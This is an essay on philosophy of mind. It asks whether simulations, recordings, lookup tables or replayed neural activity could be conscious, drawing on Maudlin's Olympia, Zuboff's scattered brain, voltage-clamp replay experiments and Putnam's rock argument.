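In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) imagines removing the unused alternatives from a robot's program one at a time. The program of the original robot, R1, copies the detailed functional organisation of a conscious being. R1's camera points at a red square the whole time, and it keeps reporting the colour. He assumes that R1 has a vivid experience of red.

R1's program has many branches, with one set of instructions for red, another for blue, and so on. Since the input never changes, R1 never uses most of them. Bishop deletes an unused branch, runs the robot again, deletes another, and continues until he reaches a robot, R2, that can do only what R1 was going to do anyway. If R1 saw red and R2 sees nothing, then at some point deleting instructions the robot wasn't going to use must have dimmed or ended its experience. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes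 that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

Bishop adapts the fading qualia argument from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). According to Bishop, Chalmers replies that the cases differ because R2 is no longer sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy.

This reply is better than it may sound. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's argument concerns functional isomorphs, systems with the same functional organisation. The woman whose neurons the surgeon replaced can still notice when someone paints the wall blue. It would be astonishing if such a clear-headed person were badly wrong about her own experience. R2 would go on reporting red in front of a blue wall, so its reports give no reason to think it is clear-headed about anything. It would be much less astonishing if those reports were wrong.

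But Bishop's early deletions leave a robot that can do almost everything R1 could. Suppose it has lost only its responses to blue. It seems to think as clearly as ever, and it insists that the red is as bright as before. If its experience has already faded a little, it is making the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds it hard to believe the woman could make. He could reply that the mistake is small at first and that the robot's ability to think declines along with its experience. This reply is coherent, but it makes the fading qualia argument look less secure.

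Bishop answers by imagining a fault that makes the robot's frame store, the memory that holds the image from its camera, contain a red square whatever the camera sees. R1 will now report red in front of a blue wall, just like R2. But its program hasn't changed, and it is reading the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same too, like that of a person hallucinating red.

The example shows that experience doesn't require a working camera, which dreams already made likely. But the fault leaves the program's internal workings intact, so the robot would still report blue if somebody put the numbers for a blue square into the frame store. Bishop's deletions remove that ability, so R1 with a faulty frame store may still differ from R2 in the way that matters.

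R2 isn't necessarily a recording, either, because even without the instructions for blue, the instructions for red can still take numbers from the frame store and use them to work out a report. Later steps still depend on what earlier steps produced. Bishop ignores this because he describes the robot as a series of whole states. Any counter fits that description, and he concludes, following Hilary Putnam, that a counter or almost any other physical object would have R1's experiences if R1 did. But deleting unused branches only produces a robot without them. Replacing that robot with a counter is a much larger change, and the small deletions don't support it.

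### The ways out

In a 2006 talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, the philosopher Ron Chrisley describes Bishop's attack as a dilemma. If a system can implement a computation without the right causal structure, what it computes depends too much on the observer to explain anybody's experience. If it needs that structure, Bishop's argument about unused alternatives applies. Maudlin needs only the second half of the dilemma. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes a requirement about counterfactuals is enough to stop every complicated object from implementing every program.

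One way out is to accept that recordings can be conscious. The arm then has a toothache with or without the spare copies, so computation isn't necessary for one. Someone who accepts this needn't say that the flip-book is conscious too, since the water in the troughs changes and the ink on the pages doesn't. But they need something other than computation to explain the arm's toothache. Perhaps going through the right series of states is enough. Someone who says so has to explain which physical changes count as the right series, and whether a counter with suitable labels would qualify.

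A more promising response distinguishes what causes what from what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a hospital's lights run on mains electricity, with a backup generator. The lights would have stayed on if the mains had failed, but the mains still powers them. Olympia's spare copies likewise change what would have happened under other conditions without changing the actual causes. They ensure that the troughs would have made a difference, but while the arm is moving, the water in one trough doesn't influence what the arm does at the next.

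Maudlin's pinball machine illustrates the same point. Removing pins that the ball never hits doesn't change what causes its motion. But if someone carried the ball along the same path, the pins would no longer deflect it. Playback and the flip-book are like carrying the ball, so we can explain why they might lack the run's experiences without appealing to unused alternatives.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle defends computationalism by arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and an actual computation. Long division is an algorithm for any pair of numbers, while dividing 91 by 7 on an envelope is a single computation. It doesn't become a different computation if the person would have got lost with larger numbers. On this approach, a run of the toothache program needs only the causes at work in that run, so the spare copies are irrelevant.

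This seems to be the best answer, but it means that matching every conditional in a program's table isn't enough to implement the program, because Olympia matches them all. Altering a page to see what follows is still a good test in ordinary cases, but an engineer could rig a recording to pass it. Maudlin would be content with this. He thinks that the causal structure behind a system's behaviour matters, and his argument doesn't rule out a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes. He objects to descriptions so abstract that they fit both such a brain and an arm surrounded by idle machinery.

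Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep the counterfactuals by basing them on dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways. Fragility is one example. A glass on a shelf is fragile because of how its own material holds together, and it stays fragile when packed in foam, although it wouldn't break if it fell. Klein proposes that computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing. Olympia's distant copies are then superfluous, and so is the metal hanging between their gears.

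This fits real computers well. A transistor's response to a signal it never receives depends on the same piece of silicon that responds to the signals it does receive, not on a spare transistor elsewhere. But Maudlin's problem can recur on a smaller scale. A tiny crack could make a logic gate give the wrong output for one pair of inputs. If the gate never receives those inputs, the crack, like the rusty chain, affects only what would have happened. Klein could say that the gate still goes through the same actual changes and that losing one disposition doesn't matter, but he would then need to say how many dispositions it can lose.

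In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Gary Bartlett argued that Klein's defense of computationalism fails. The paper's title places computational theories of experience "between a rock and a hard place". The rock refers to the problem that even a rock computes far too much if systems don't have to be sensitive to their inputs. The hard place is Maudlin's idle machinery. Anyone who can't find a version of computationalism that avoids both problems should reject it as a theory of experience. They could still hold that things not made of flesh can feel, but they would lose a simple account of why a simulated brain would feel anything, and would have to find another or conclude that it wouldn't.

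*Olympia and Other O-Machines* (Klein, 2015) instead classes Olympia, along with anything else that reproduces a preset series of changes, as an O-machine. This is Alan Turing's idea of a machine that can consult an "oracle", which supplies answers without calculating them. Klein distinguishes machines by their basic operations, the most elementary points where someone could intervene. Klara can be altered wherever it reads a trough or changes state, but Olympia's arm only carries out the next item on a fixed list. On this account, Olympia still computes but has a different architecture, so a computationalist who thinks that experience needs an ordinary Turing machine or its equivalent can deny that Olympia has a toothache. The way a machine computes then matters as well as the program it satisfies.

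The remaining option is to deny that experience depends only on what is happening in the system. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes something like this. On that theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it is able to fire, but not if a drug has disabled it. This is less strange for a neuron in a working brain than for a copy of Klara at the end of a slack chain, but the principle is similar. Maudlin argues that abandoning supervenience doesn't explain how a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache. Abandoning it also undermines the usual reasons for thinking that silicon could replace neurons, since those reasons assume that only the pattern of activity matters.

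Standish keeps the claim that experience depends on physical activity by appealing to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the alternatives do occur in other branches of reality. In some branch the water level is wrong and a copy of Klara starts up, so the spare copies aren't inert across the branches as a whole. This formally removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why someone's toothache in this branch should depend on whether a chain pulls or breaks in another.

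Standish also suggests a solution that doesn't need other branches. Perhaps a computation can be conscious only if it takes input from a physical environment that is not itself computational. A dreaming brain would still meet this condition because it is full of random noise. But if so, a deterministic simulation of John Smith with all its input fixed in advance wouldn't suffer even on its first run, and neither would many of the other simulations that worry people.

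### Caches and lookup tables

Olympia is impractical, but ordinary software does something similar. Many programs keep a cache of earlier results so that they don't have to calculate them again. Suppose a brain simulator caches every state it reaches, together with the state that followed. Before each step, it looks for the current state in the cache and calculates the next state only if it doesn't find a stored one to fetch.

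On a second run from the same starting point, the program finds every state in the cache, so it calculates nothing. It still contains the code for calculating, and if a cosmic ray altered a state, the program would not find it in the cache and would use that code again. The unused code therefore plays the same role as Olympia's spare copies, and deleting it just before the second run would be like letting the chains rust.

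This cache and playback select the next state differently. During playback, the computer fetches state 501 because it has just fetched state 500. The cached program looks up whatever followed the state now in memory, so in the three-bit machine it would look under 010 and find 101. The present state therefore helps to cause the next one, even without the code for calculating it. This makes a cached second run closer to running the program than playback is, although both fetch the same states from the same disk.

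But the cached run uses the whole brain state to look up the whole of the next one, so the simulated injury no longer acts on the simulated alarm separately from everything else, as it did in the first run. If the program cached results for each neuron instead, it would look up a neuron's response to its inputs and pass the result to the neuron's neighbours, so the neurons would again affect one another.

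The same is true of the lookup tables that a commenter on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* broke into smaller and smaller pieces. A complete table, unlike a cache, has a row for every case. The following figures assume that neurons and regions have simple on-off inputs and no memory, and that a whole brain state takes up 120 terabytes, as guessed earlier.

| What one table covers | Number of rows | What still affects what |
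|---|---|---|
| A logic gate with two inputs | 4 | Gates affect other gates |
| A neuron with 1,000 inputs | About 10³⁰¹ | Neurons affect other neurons |
| A brain region with a million inputs | A number with about 301,000 digits | Regions affect other regions |
| A whole brain | A number with about 289 trillion digits | One whole state determines the next |

A simulation can therefore use lookup tables. A larger table replaces more of the brain's internal interactions with a single lookup. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, replacing each neuron with a table preserves it, but replacing a whole region with one table might not. If experience only requires regions to affect one another, the larger tables preserve it too. Nobody knows which parts matter, but the disagreement is now mostly about the scale of the causal organisation rather than the use of lookups.

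In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a lookup table to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far, and types the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a jukebox.

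The list would be extremely long. If the person types 3,000 characters in the hour, using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴²⁹⁴ things they might type. But Block's argument only requires the list to be finite, and it is. His machine has a sensible reply to everything the person could type, so if it is deficient, the reason can't be a lack of alternatives. The flip-book has no alternatives, yet both it and Block's machine seem to lack the processes that originally produced the answers.

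A mailing-list post, *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, suggests a version of Olympia that comes close to Block's machine. Instead of a spare copy of Klara for each trough, it has another simple arm for each path that Klara might have taken. If the path can branch in two at every step, ten steps could need 1,024 arms, and 300 steps could need more arms than there are atoms in the observable universe. This machine would also respond correctly to other data, but it would contain no copy of Klara. Someone who thought that the spare copies gave Olympia a mind because they were so sophisticated would have to accept that a collection of simple arms could do the same.

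### Whether there is a line

A program can also mix calculation with playback. Suppose it calculates most of John Smith's states but loads every tenth one from the old trace, regardless of the current state. If someone altered a state, the effects would last less than ten milliseconds before the next loaded state replaced them. If the program loaded only every thousandth state, the effects could last nearly a second. It could also calculate half the brain and load the other half at every step. Nothing in the mechanism determines what proportion of loaded states would turn a run into playback.

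The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't matter for the words. People can distinguish repairing a boat from rebuilding it even though no exact number of replacement planks separates the two. But it may matter for experience. Many philosophers think there is either something it is like to be a system or nothing, with no halfway case. If they are right, then either loading one more state would end the agony completely at some point in a smooth series of mechanisms, or the whole series must fall on one side of the boundary.

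Some of the mixed cases can be described in more ordinary terms. If one state is loaded each second and the rest are calculated, it seems natural to say that the simulation suffers for one second after another, and that the joins make no difference. If half the brain is loaded, the pain might be fainter, or lack some of what normally goes with it. These descriptions get harder to believe as the calculated stretches shrink to a few milliseconds. They also leave open when the pain disappears completely, since a faint pain is still a pain.

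Anyone who accepts the causal answer to Maudlin can judge the flip-book without settling that question, because the book isn't a mixed case. None of its 10,000 pages comes from the page before it, either by calculation or by lookup.

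## Replaying recorded activity in the original neurons

If a flip-book of brain states feels nothing because no page causes the next, then a brain whose neurons fired in the right pattern without making one another fire should feel nothing either. Many people find this harder to accept about the brain than about the book. Paper is very unlike a brain, but here the whole brain would still be there and active.

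### Zuboff's scattered brain

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is a work of philosophical fiction in which the connections in a brain are broken a few at a time. A rich young man learns that a disease is rotting his whole body except his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath of nutrients and use electrodes to make its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences, such as looking down through a hole in the ice on a pond. The friends all believe a person's experience depends on his neural activity, so they expect him to enjoy the pond as much as if he were standing over it.

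One night a drunken watchman puts his arm in the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends consider connecting them by wire or radio, but either way the impulses would arrive slightly too late. One friend suggests fitting each hemisphere with a cartridge programmed to deliver the impulses it would have received from the other. The hemispheres then no longer need to exchange impulses, so they can go to laboratories on opposite sides of town. The friends soon decide that the two halves of an experience don't need to run on the same day either.

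At every stage, a colleague called Cassander worries that a whole experience may require the hemispheres to be close together or causally connected. The others ask how either hemisphere would know, since nothing in the left one registers whether its impulses come from the right one or from a cartridge. If they connected a mouth to it, it would report the same pleasure as ever.

Their reply assumes that a change can't end an experience unless the person could notice it. But a patient under general anaesthetic doesn't notice that her experience has stopped, because she notices nothing. The reply also proves too much, since no single neuron registers whether any other neuron exists.

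Zuboff's story continues a thousand years later, when every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. The attendants routinely replace worn neurons with others of the same type, and an attendant named Spoilar realises that a single neuron of each type could therefore do the work of all the others. The attendants' own heads contain neurons of every type, firing all the time, so every experience the project aims to produce must already be happening. Spoilar's own experiences might also depend on nothing more than similar unrelated firings. He would then have no reason to trust them as evidence of anything, including the brain science that started the project.

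Spoilar concludes that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right. The story leaves open which of Cassander's conditions to keep. Requiring the right timing doesn't help much, because among billions of active brains there is always a neuron of the right type firing at the right moment. Distance alone seems irrelevant, since hemispheres connected by fast enough wires would still affect each other as before. Requiring the neurons to make one another fire does exclude Spoilar's clouds, along with the programmed cartridges.

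### Recording every neuron

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a 2022 essay in PLOS Biology, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Electrodes record every action potential, the brief electrical spike by which a neuron signals, from every neuron in her brain. A controller then forces the same neurons to produce the same spikes again.

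A neuron's recorded activity can be replayed with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that compares the neuron's voltage with a chosen value and injects whatever current is needed to remove the difference. Physiologists have used one to replay a spike at a single large synapse in a squid. They recorded the spike in the sending cell and forced that cell to repeat it, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had the first time. Doing this for a whole human brain would require recording from 86 billion neurons. The largest recording array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, so at one channel per neuron, the recording would take about 1.3 million arrays.

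The essay tests the hypothesis that spikes cause consciousness by considering whether the participant sees green during the replay. If she doesn't, the same spikes in the same neurons came with an experience originally but not in the replay, so something besides the spikes must account for the experience, and the hypothesis is false. Anyone who thinks she does see green can keep the hypothesis, but has to defend it in cases where her brain is changed further.

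Next, her neurons get receptors that close when light falls on them. With the light on, a neuron still releases its chemical messengers, but they no longer affect the voltage of the neuron on the other side of the synapse. The spikes don't change, because the controller supplies them. Anyone who thinks her experience ends here has to explain how the synapses could matter when they have no effect on which neurons fire, while anyone who thinks it continues has to accept that neurons with no influence on one another can see green together.

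Finally, a surgeon cuts her visual cortex free but leaves it in place, then takes it out of her head, while the replay continues in every neuron. (Surgeons already remove healthy tissue to reach the source of some epilepsies, and researchers can keep many of its neurons alive for a couple of days.) Anyone who says that the cut ends the experience has to explain why cutting the tissue matters when blocking every synapse didn't. If only the removal ends it, then experience depends on how far the cortex is from the rest of her brain. If she still sees green, the surgeon can go on cutting until every neuron lies by itself, as in Zuboff's baths.

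Some of these answers require giving up more than others. Anyone who says no at the start must give up the claim that the right spikes are enough for experience however they are caused, but few people who study the brain need a claim that strong. Spikes could still be essential to experience because of their effects on other neurons.

Gidon and colleagues support their argument by comparing the brain with other organs. If a machine recorded the activity of a heart's muscle cells and forced them to repeat it, the heart would pump blood. A stomach replayed in the same way would digest food. So why wouldn't a replayed brain be conscious? One possible answer is that some activities consist of parts affecting each other. Two actors reading out the transcript of a debate say every word of it, but neither answers or persuades the other. Pumping only requires the muscle to push on the blood, whatever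 made it contract. The comparison with the heart doesn't settle whether experience is more like pumping or arguing, which is the point in dispute.

It is hard to see how anyone could tell from a replay whether consciousness rests on neural activity or on cause and effect, though the essay presents replay as a decisive test. The participant would press the button whether or not she saw green, because the controller drives her motor neurons too. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help, since the replay would probably leave the same traces in her synapses as the original experience, so she would remember seeing green even if she hadn't.

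Replaying only part of the brain looks more promising. Blind people with electrodes in their visual cortex already have visual experiences, some of them in colour. Gidon and colleagues point out that if neurons' influence on one another matters, adding more electrodes could eventually weaken the experience instead of enriching it. But suppose that clamps replay the activity of the participant's whole visual cortex and leave the rest of her brain alone. The rest would receive the same signals as when she saw green, so she would sincerely report seeing it. Either she would be right, or she would be mistaken about her own experience, the kind of mistake Chalmers finds so hard to believe of the woman with artificial neurons. A mistake becomes more plausible as the clamps cover more of her brain, because less of it is free to judge anything.

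Researchers could study the neural circuits of agonising pain by replaying their recorded activity in an animal's brain. If replay brings back the experience, they would be hurting the animal again. If it doesn't, the animal would feel no more than it would under a strong anaesthetic, even while it cried out.

### A clamp that injects no current

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, use the same idea to argue against computationalism, and this time they simulated the experiment. Their model has five identical neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it, and two input nodes that represent the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex. Green light switches on both nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on only one node, so only one neuron fires.

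A simulated voltage clamp made each neuron's voltage follow a recording taken under green light. In darkness, the clamp supplied the current that the missing inputs would have supplied. Under red light, one node was already working, so the clamp made up only for the other. Under green light, it injected no current.

But while the clamp is on, all five neurons fire whatever the colour of the light, so the network can't respond differently to green and red. The amplifier does nothing when it is off, and also when it is on with nothing to correct. The authors distinguish these two cases and call a clamp that is on but idle a "counterfactual eraser".

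Their argument starts from the computationalist's premise that experience depends on which computation a system performs, which depends partly on what the system would do with other inputs. Switching on the clamp changes what the network would do with other inputs, so it changes the computation and may change or end the experience. But under green light, the clamp makes no difference to any neuron's voltage, and the neurons go on making one another fire. The computationalist therefore has to say that the clamp can alter what a brain feels without changing its activity. Maudlin's Olympia raises the same worry with idle machinery that adds alternative responses instead of removing them.

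The simulation demonstrates, rather than tests, that a clamp injects no current into a neuron that already has the right voltage, just as a thermostat doesn't turn on the heating in a room that is already warm enough. Five neurons are enough to show this. Readers don't need to believe that these five see green, because the authors use them as a stand-in for whatever computation readers think produces experience. The model therefore can't show whether any computation does. The claim that the clamp changes the computation follows from the authors' definition of computation and their decision to count the clamp as part of the computer, not from the simulation.

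For the clamp to do nothing, the model must also repeat itself exactly. Living neurons are noisy, so a real clamp would keep making small corrections, replacing their current noise with the noise in the recording. The paradox arises in its pure form only in a system that can repeat itself exactly, such as a deterministic simulation of John Smith.

The decision to count the clamp is the weakest part of the argument. If a father jogs beside his daughter's bicycle with his hands an inch from the handlebars, ready to correct any wobble, she couldn't swerve if she tried. But as long as he doesn't touch the handlebars, she is riding by herself, and his hands don't change how she does it. The neurons under an idle clamp likewise keep their own tendency to respond to red light, as Klein's glass stays fragile when packed in foam.

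The authors reply that shining a red light proves that the system's functional organisation has changed. It does prove that the network and the clamp together are organised differently from the network alone, but not that the experience belongs to the two together. The authors also grant that a subject could wear glasses that turned every colour to green without changing the computation behind her experience of green, although she, like the clamped network, could never respond to red. They place the glasses outside this computation and the clamp inside it because the clamp controls the network's own states. Under green light, however, the clamp doesn't change those states.

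They compare the clamp with a device in a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Someone has secretly implanted the device in Jones's brain to make him commit a wrong act if he wavers. He doesn't waver, the device never intervenes, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. They ask whether a computationalist could still blame Jones if an idle clamp might have taken away his consciousness. But the comparison can equally support the computationalist. If an idle device doesn't make the act any less Jones's own, it is natural to think it doesn't diminish his experience either.

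Chalmers's test for implementation is harder to meet, because many of the conditionals it requires are false while the clamp is on. A computationalist can avoid this problem by judging implementation by the actual causes of the activity, which are the same under an idle clamp as in the original run. The best answer to Olympia also relied on actual causes.

The simulation also exposes a gap in the essay of 2022, which describes the voltage clamp as taking over from the connections between the neurons. A clamp of this kind only corrects differences. With the synapses working and every neuron firing as recorded, the neurons supply one another with most of the current they need, and the clamp adds whatever is missing, such as input from the eyes. They are still making one another fire. That stops when the receptors close and the clamps have to supply everything. So a reader can consistently say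 that the participant sees green during the replay and stops seeing it when her synapses no longer work. Gidon and colleagues take this answer to imply that the chemistry of the synapse plays a central role in consciousness, but it requires only that neurons influence one another. (A cruder machine that overwrote every voltage, whatever the neuron was doing, would break the links from the start.)

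### Replies from critics

Few critics seem to have answered either paper in print. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022), about a preprint of the earlier paper, denies that the thought experiment challenges the major theories of consciousness. It also discusses a similar thought experiment by Anna Schapiro.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a form of computationalism that applies to recordings in general. Like Chalmers, they require a system to match a computation across a range of inputs and interventions. A "trace player", which only stores the outputs for one series of inputs, fails this test, and so does the flip-book.

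The test also excludes any replay that overwrites the neurons. But it makes the idle clamp a bigger problem, because the clamp would undo any change someone made to a neuron's voltage. Kanai and Ma could still draw the system's boundary around the neurons and treat the clamp as part of the surroundings, like the father's hands.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Campero, Shiller and colleagues, including Aru, survey objections to digital consciousness. They classify the worry about counterfactuals as an objection to computationalism that leaves open whether a digital machine could be conscious.

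They also cite Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed quiet anyway. This somewhat supports the view that experience depends on actual activity. But an anaesthetic changes both what neurons do and what they could do, so it can't show which matters.

### What theories of consciousness imply for the replay

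In their 2022 essay, Gidon and colleagues also consider what existing theories imply about the replay. These implications are their own inferences, except in the case of dendritic integration theory, which they proposed. According to this theory, consciousness depends on signals that reach the upper branches of certain large neurons in the cortex and influence whether those neurons fire. Anaesthetics disrupt that influence. A clamp on the cell body bypasses it, and Gidon and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't settle whether the influence itself matters or only the resulting firing.

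Other theories have the same ambiguity. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory and speech. Gidon and colleagues infer that a replay could preserve experience, since it reproduces the pattern of broadcasting, and that the theory doesn't rule out consciousness in a scattered brain. This seems too quick. If a thousand radios each play their own tape of the same speech, nobody is broadcasting it. A workspace theorist can likewise say that neurons aren't broadcasting when they get all their activity from a controller. This reply wouldn't be ad hoc, because the theory has always been about making information available to other systems.

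Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory ties experience to feedback between areas of the cortex. The essay infers that feedback matters because it makes neurons fire, and that a controller could make them fire instead, even in a scattered brain. But feedback consists of some neurons influencing others, so a supporter of the theory could answer that the scattered brain has the firing without the feedback.

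According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought, or something like one, about being in that state. Gidon and colleagues infer that a replay could reproduce this thought too. Their inference depends on whether forcing the right neurons to fire amounts to a thought about seeing green, and many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends on what causes it.

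Theories that put more weight on the brain's physical nature make it more plausible that the replay produces experience. If consciousness lies in the brain's electromagnetic field, the participant should see green for as long as the field stays the same. Gidon and colleagues think that could be until a surgeon removes part of her cortex. The field might change sooner, since currents at the synapses produce much of the field around neurons, and closing the receptors stops those currents.

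Searle attributed consciousness to causal powers of the brain that he didn't identify. As one possibility, the essay suggests that if the important power lay in the passage of spikes along nerve fibres, the replay would preserve it. Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A replayed brain is still alive, so it could meet that condition, though being alive may not be enough.

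### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory most firmly rules out suffering in the replay. Its supporters start with axioms about what every experience is like, for example that it is unified, and look for a physical structure with matching properties, which they find in a system's power to affect itself. They calculate this power from the probability of each next state given every possible present state, including states that never occur. Φ (phi) measures how much of the causal structure belongs to the system as a whole and not to its parts taken separately.

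The three-bit machine illustrates why a clamp matters. Its rule takes each of the eight states to a different successor, so if it is now in 101, it must have been in 010 one step earlier. If a clamp forces it into 101 at that step, it would reach 101 from any of the eight states. The previous state then makes no difference, so the machine has no power over its own next state for Φ to measure. This is true even if the machine was in 010 and would have reached 101 without the clamp.

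The theory therefore depends much less on what neurons are doing than on how they could affect one another. Φ could be high in a brain whose neurons are all silent and very low in one with normal activity.

Both replay papers infer from integrated information theory that the participant loses consciousness, or most of it, as soon as the clamps are on. Larissa Albantakis, one of the theory's developers, reviewed *Does neural computation feel like something?*, which lends some credibility to its account of the theory, though a reviewer doesn't endorse everything in a paper. The paper argues that the idle clamp doesn't refute the theory, because the theory doesn't make experience depend on what a system is doing. But anyone who can't believe that an idle clamp could end an experience has the same reason to doubt this theory as to doubt a computational one.

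Because the theory emphasizes causal power, its supporters also deny that many running simulations have experiences. Simulated neurons are stored numbers that change only when a processor changes them, so the relevant causal structure belongs to the processor and memory. That structure is much the same whether the program simulates a brain or calculates a payroll.

Chalmers has asked why Φ couldn't be high at a more abstract level of description, with the simulated neurons as the parts. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level, because all the simulated interactions pass through components such as the processor. They reproduce an example with three networks, each with three on-off units. All three count to eight and go through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected differently, so their Φ differs. The first network has a high Φ, the second has a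 lower one, and the third has none as a whole because it splits into two separate systems.

Kanai and Ma report that Findlay and colleagues (2024), who support the theory, compared a simple system of logical units with an ordinary stored-program computer simulating it. The computer reproduced everything the system did, but according to the theory the two were not equivalent in experience.

### The book and the original run

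Supporters of these theories would probably all deny that the flip-book feels anything. Biological theories rule it out because it has no living tissue, and field theories because it has nothing like a brain's electromagnetic field. Integrated information theory rules it out because its pages don't affect one another, so there is no causal power between them for Φ to measure.

Functionalists think that the material doesn't matter. A functionalist who says that a scattered brain still sees green accepts that neurons needn't influence one another. In that case, lamps that flashed in the recorded pattern should do as well as neurons. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, a preprint, explores such variations by changing what physically carries the recorded pattern and asking whether consciousness and intelligence would survive. It is a small step from flashing lamps to pages that show the same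 pattern as they turn. So a functionalist who wants to deny that flipping through the book simulates suffering should probably also deny that the scattered brain sees green, because the parts don't influence one another in either case.

*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) describes a wooden machine that writes rows of X and O in the sand as it computes, and argues that a machine that merely copied the symbols would have to produce the same experiences. But it dismisses as magic the idea that someone could create experiences by running their fingers over the finished rows or looking at them. On this view, playback could produce experience because it writes the states again, whereas flipping through a book only reads them. However, copied symbols don't affect one another any more than finished ones do, so it is unclear why writing them should make the difference.

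The theories are more evenly divided over the original run. Global workspace and higher-order theories describe functions that a computer could perform, so their supporters have some reason to think that the simulated John Smith suffered. In a commentary on a report from the AI company Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, write that the machine in question approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing. But they advise caution because its anatomy and sense of self differ from a person's and it has no body or lasting memory of events. Most of these reservations would not apply to a faithful simulation of a human brain, which would include the memory and the sense of self and could be given a simulated body.

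According to Kanai and Ma, if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then a simulation that physically has the same organisation is conscious, but not every simulation has it. Recurrent processing theory concerns feedback in the cortex, and its supporters could disagree about whether feedback in a program is the same thing. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

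In the table, "stated" marks a verdict from people who hold the theory, and "inferred" marks one that somebody else has drawn from it.

| Theory | Replay in the neurons | Flip-book | Original run on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Possibly conscious (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Possibly conscious (inferred) |
| Recurrent processing | Possibly conscious (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
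| Higher-order | Possibly conscious (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Possibly conscious (inferred) |
| Dendritic integration | Left open (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Integrated information | Not conscious, or much less so (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Not equivalent to a brain (stated for a simpler system) |
| Electromagnetic field | Conscious while the field is unchanged (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
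| Biological naturalism | Possibly conscious (inferred) | Not conscious (inferred) | Unlikely (stated) |

A computationalist would probably worry most about the computer that first simulated John Smith's torture, and less about anything someone does with the recording afterwards. On a biological theory, the computer may never have hurt anyone, but forcing the recorded activity back into a living brain might hurt someone.

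## Who decides what the marks mean

Every verdict so far has assumed that the flip-book's pages show John Smith's brain in agony. A page is only ink on paper, so a reader needs a decoding to get a brain state from it, and more than one decoding is always available. Someone who reads each of the four pages of the three-bit book from right to left gets 001, 010, 101 and 011 instead of 100, 010, 101 and 110.

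The natural reply is that the right decoding is the one the printer used. The right decoding would then be a historical fact, whether or not anyone could read the book. Clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete, for example, were lists of sheep even during the three thousand years when nobody could read them.

A book's history determines what it records, but is a poor guide to whether flipping through it causes suffering. Suppose a faulty printer, printing characters at random, happens to produce a book identical to John Smith's. Only the original records his agony. But a reader who flips through both books does the same thing each time, so it is hard to see how one flipping could cause suffering if the other doesn't. Anyone who thinks the flipping matters therefore needs a decoding that depends on the marks as they are now, and there are far too many such decodings to choose from.

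### A rock and a wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam had once defended the view that the mind is a machine of this kind, but by then he wanted to refute it.

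Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ stand for all the total states the rock is in during the first minute, s₂ for those of the second, and so on up to s₇.
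3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

Putnam adds that *a* causes *b*, because someone who knew the laws of nature and everything acting on the rock could work out that *b* would follow.

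We could have chosen any automaton. If we map the first four minutes to 100, 010, 101 and 110, the rock goes through the trace of the three-bit machine. If we divide ten seconds into 10,000 milliseconds and map each one to a state of John Smith's brain while he is in agony, the rock goes through those states. A blank book would work too, because no two sheets of paper have the same fibres. We could map the fibres of each sheet to a state of his brain in agony, or map the same sheets to his brain states while he enjoys his lunch.

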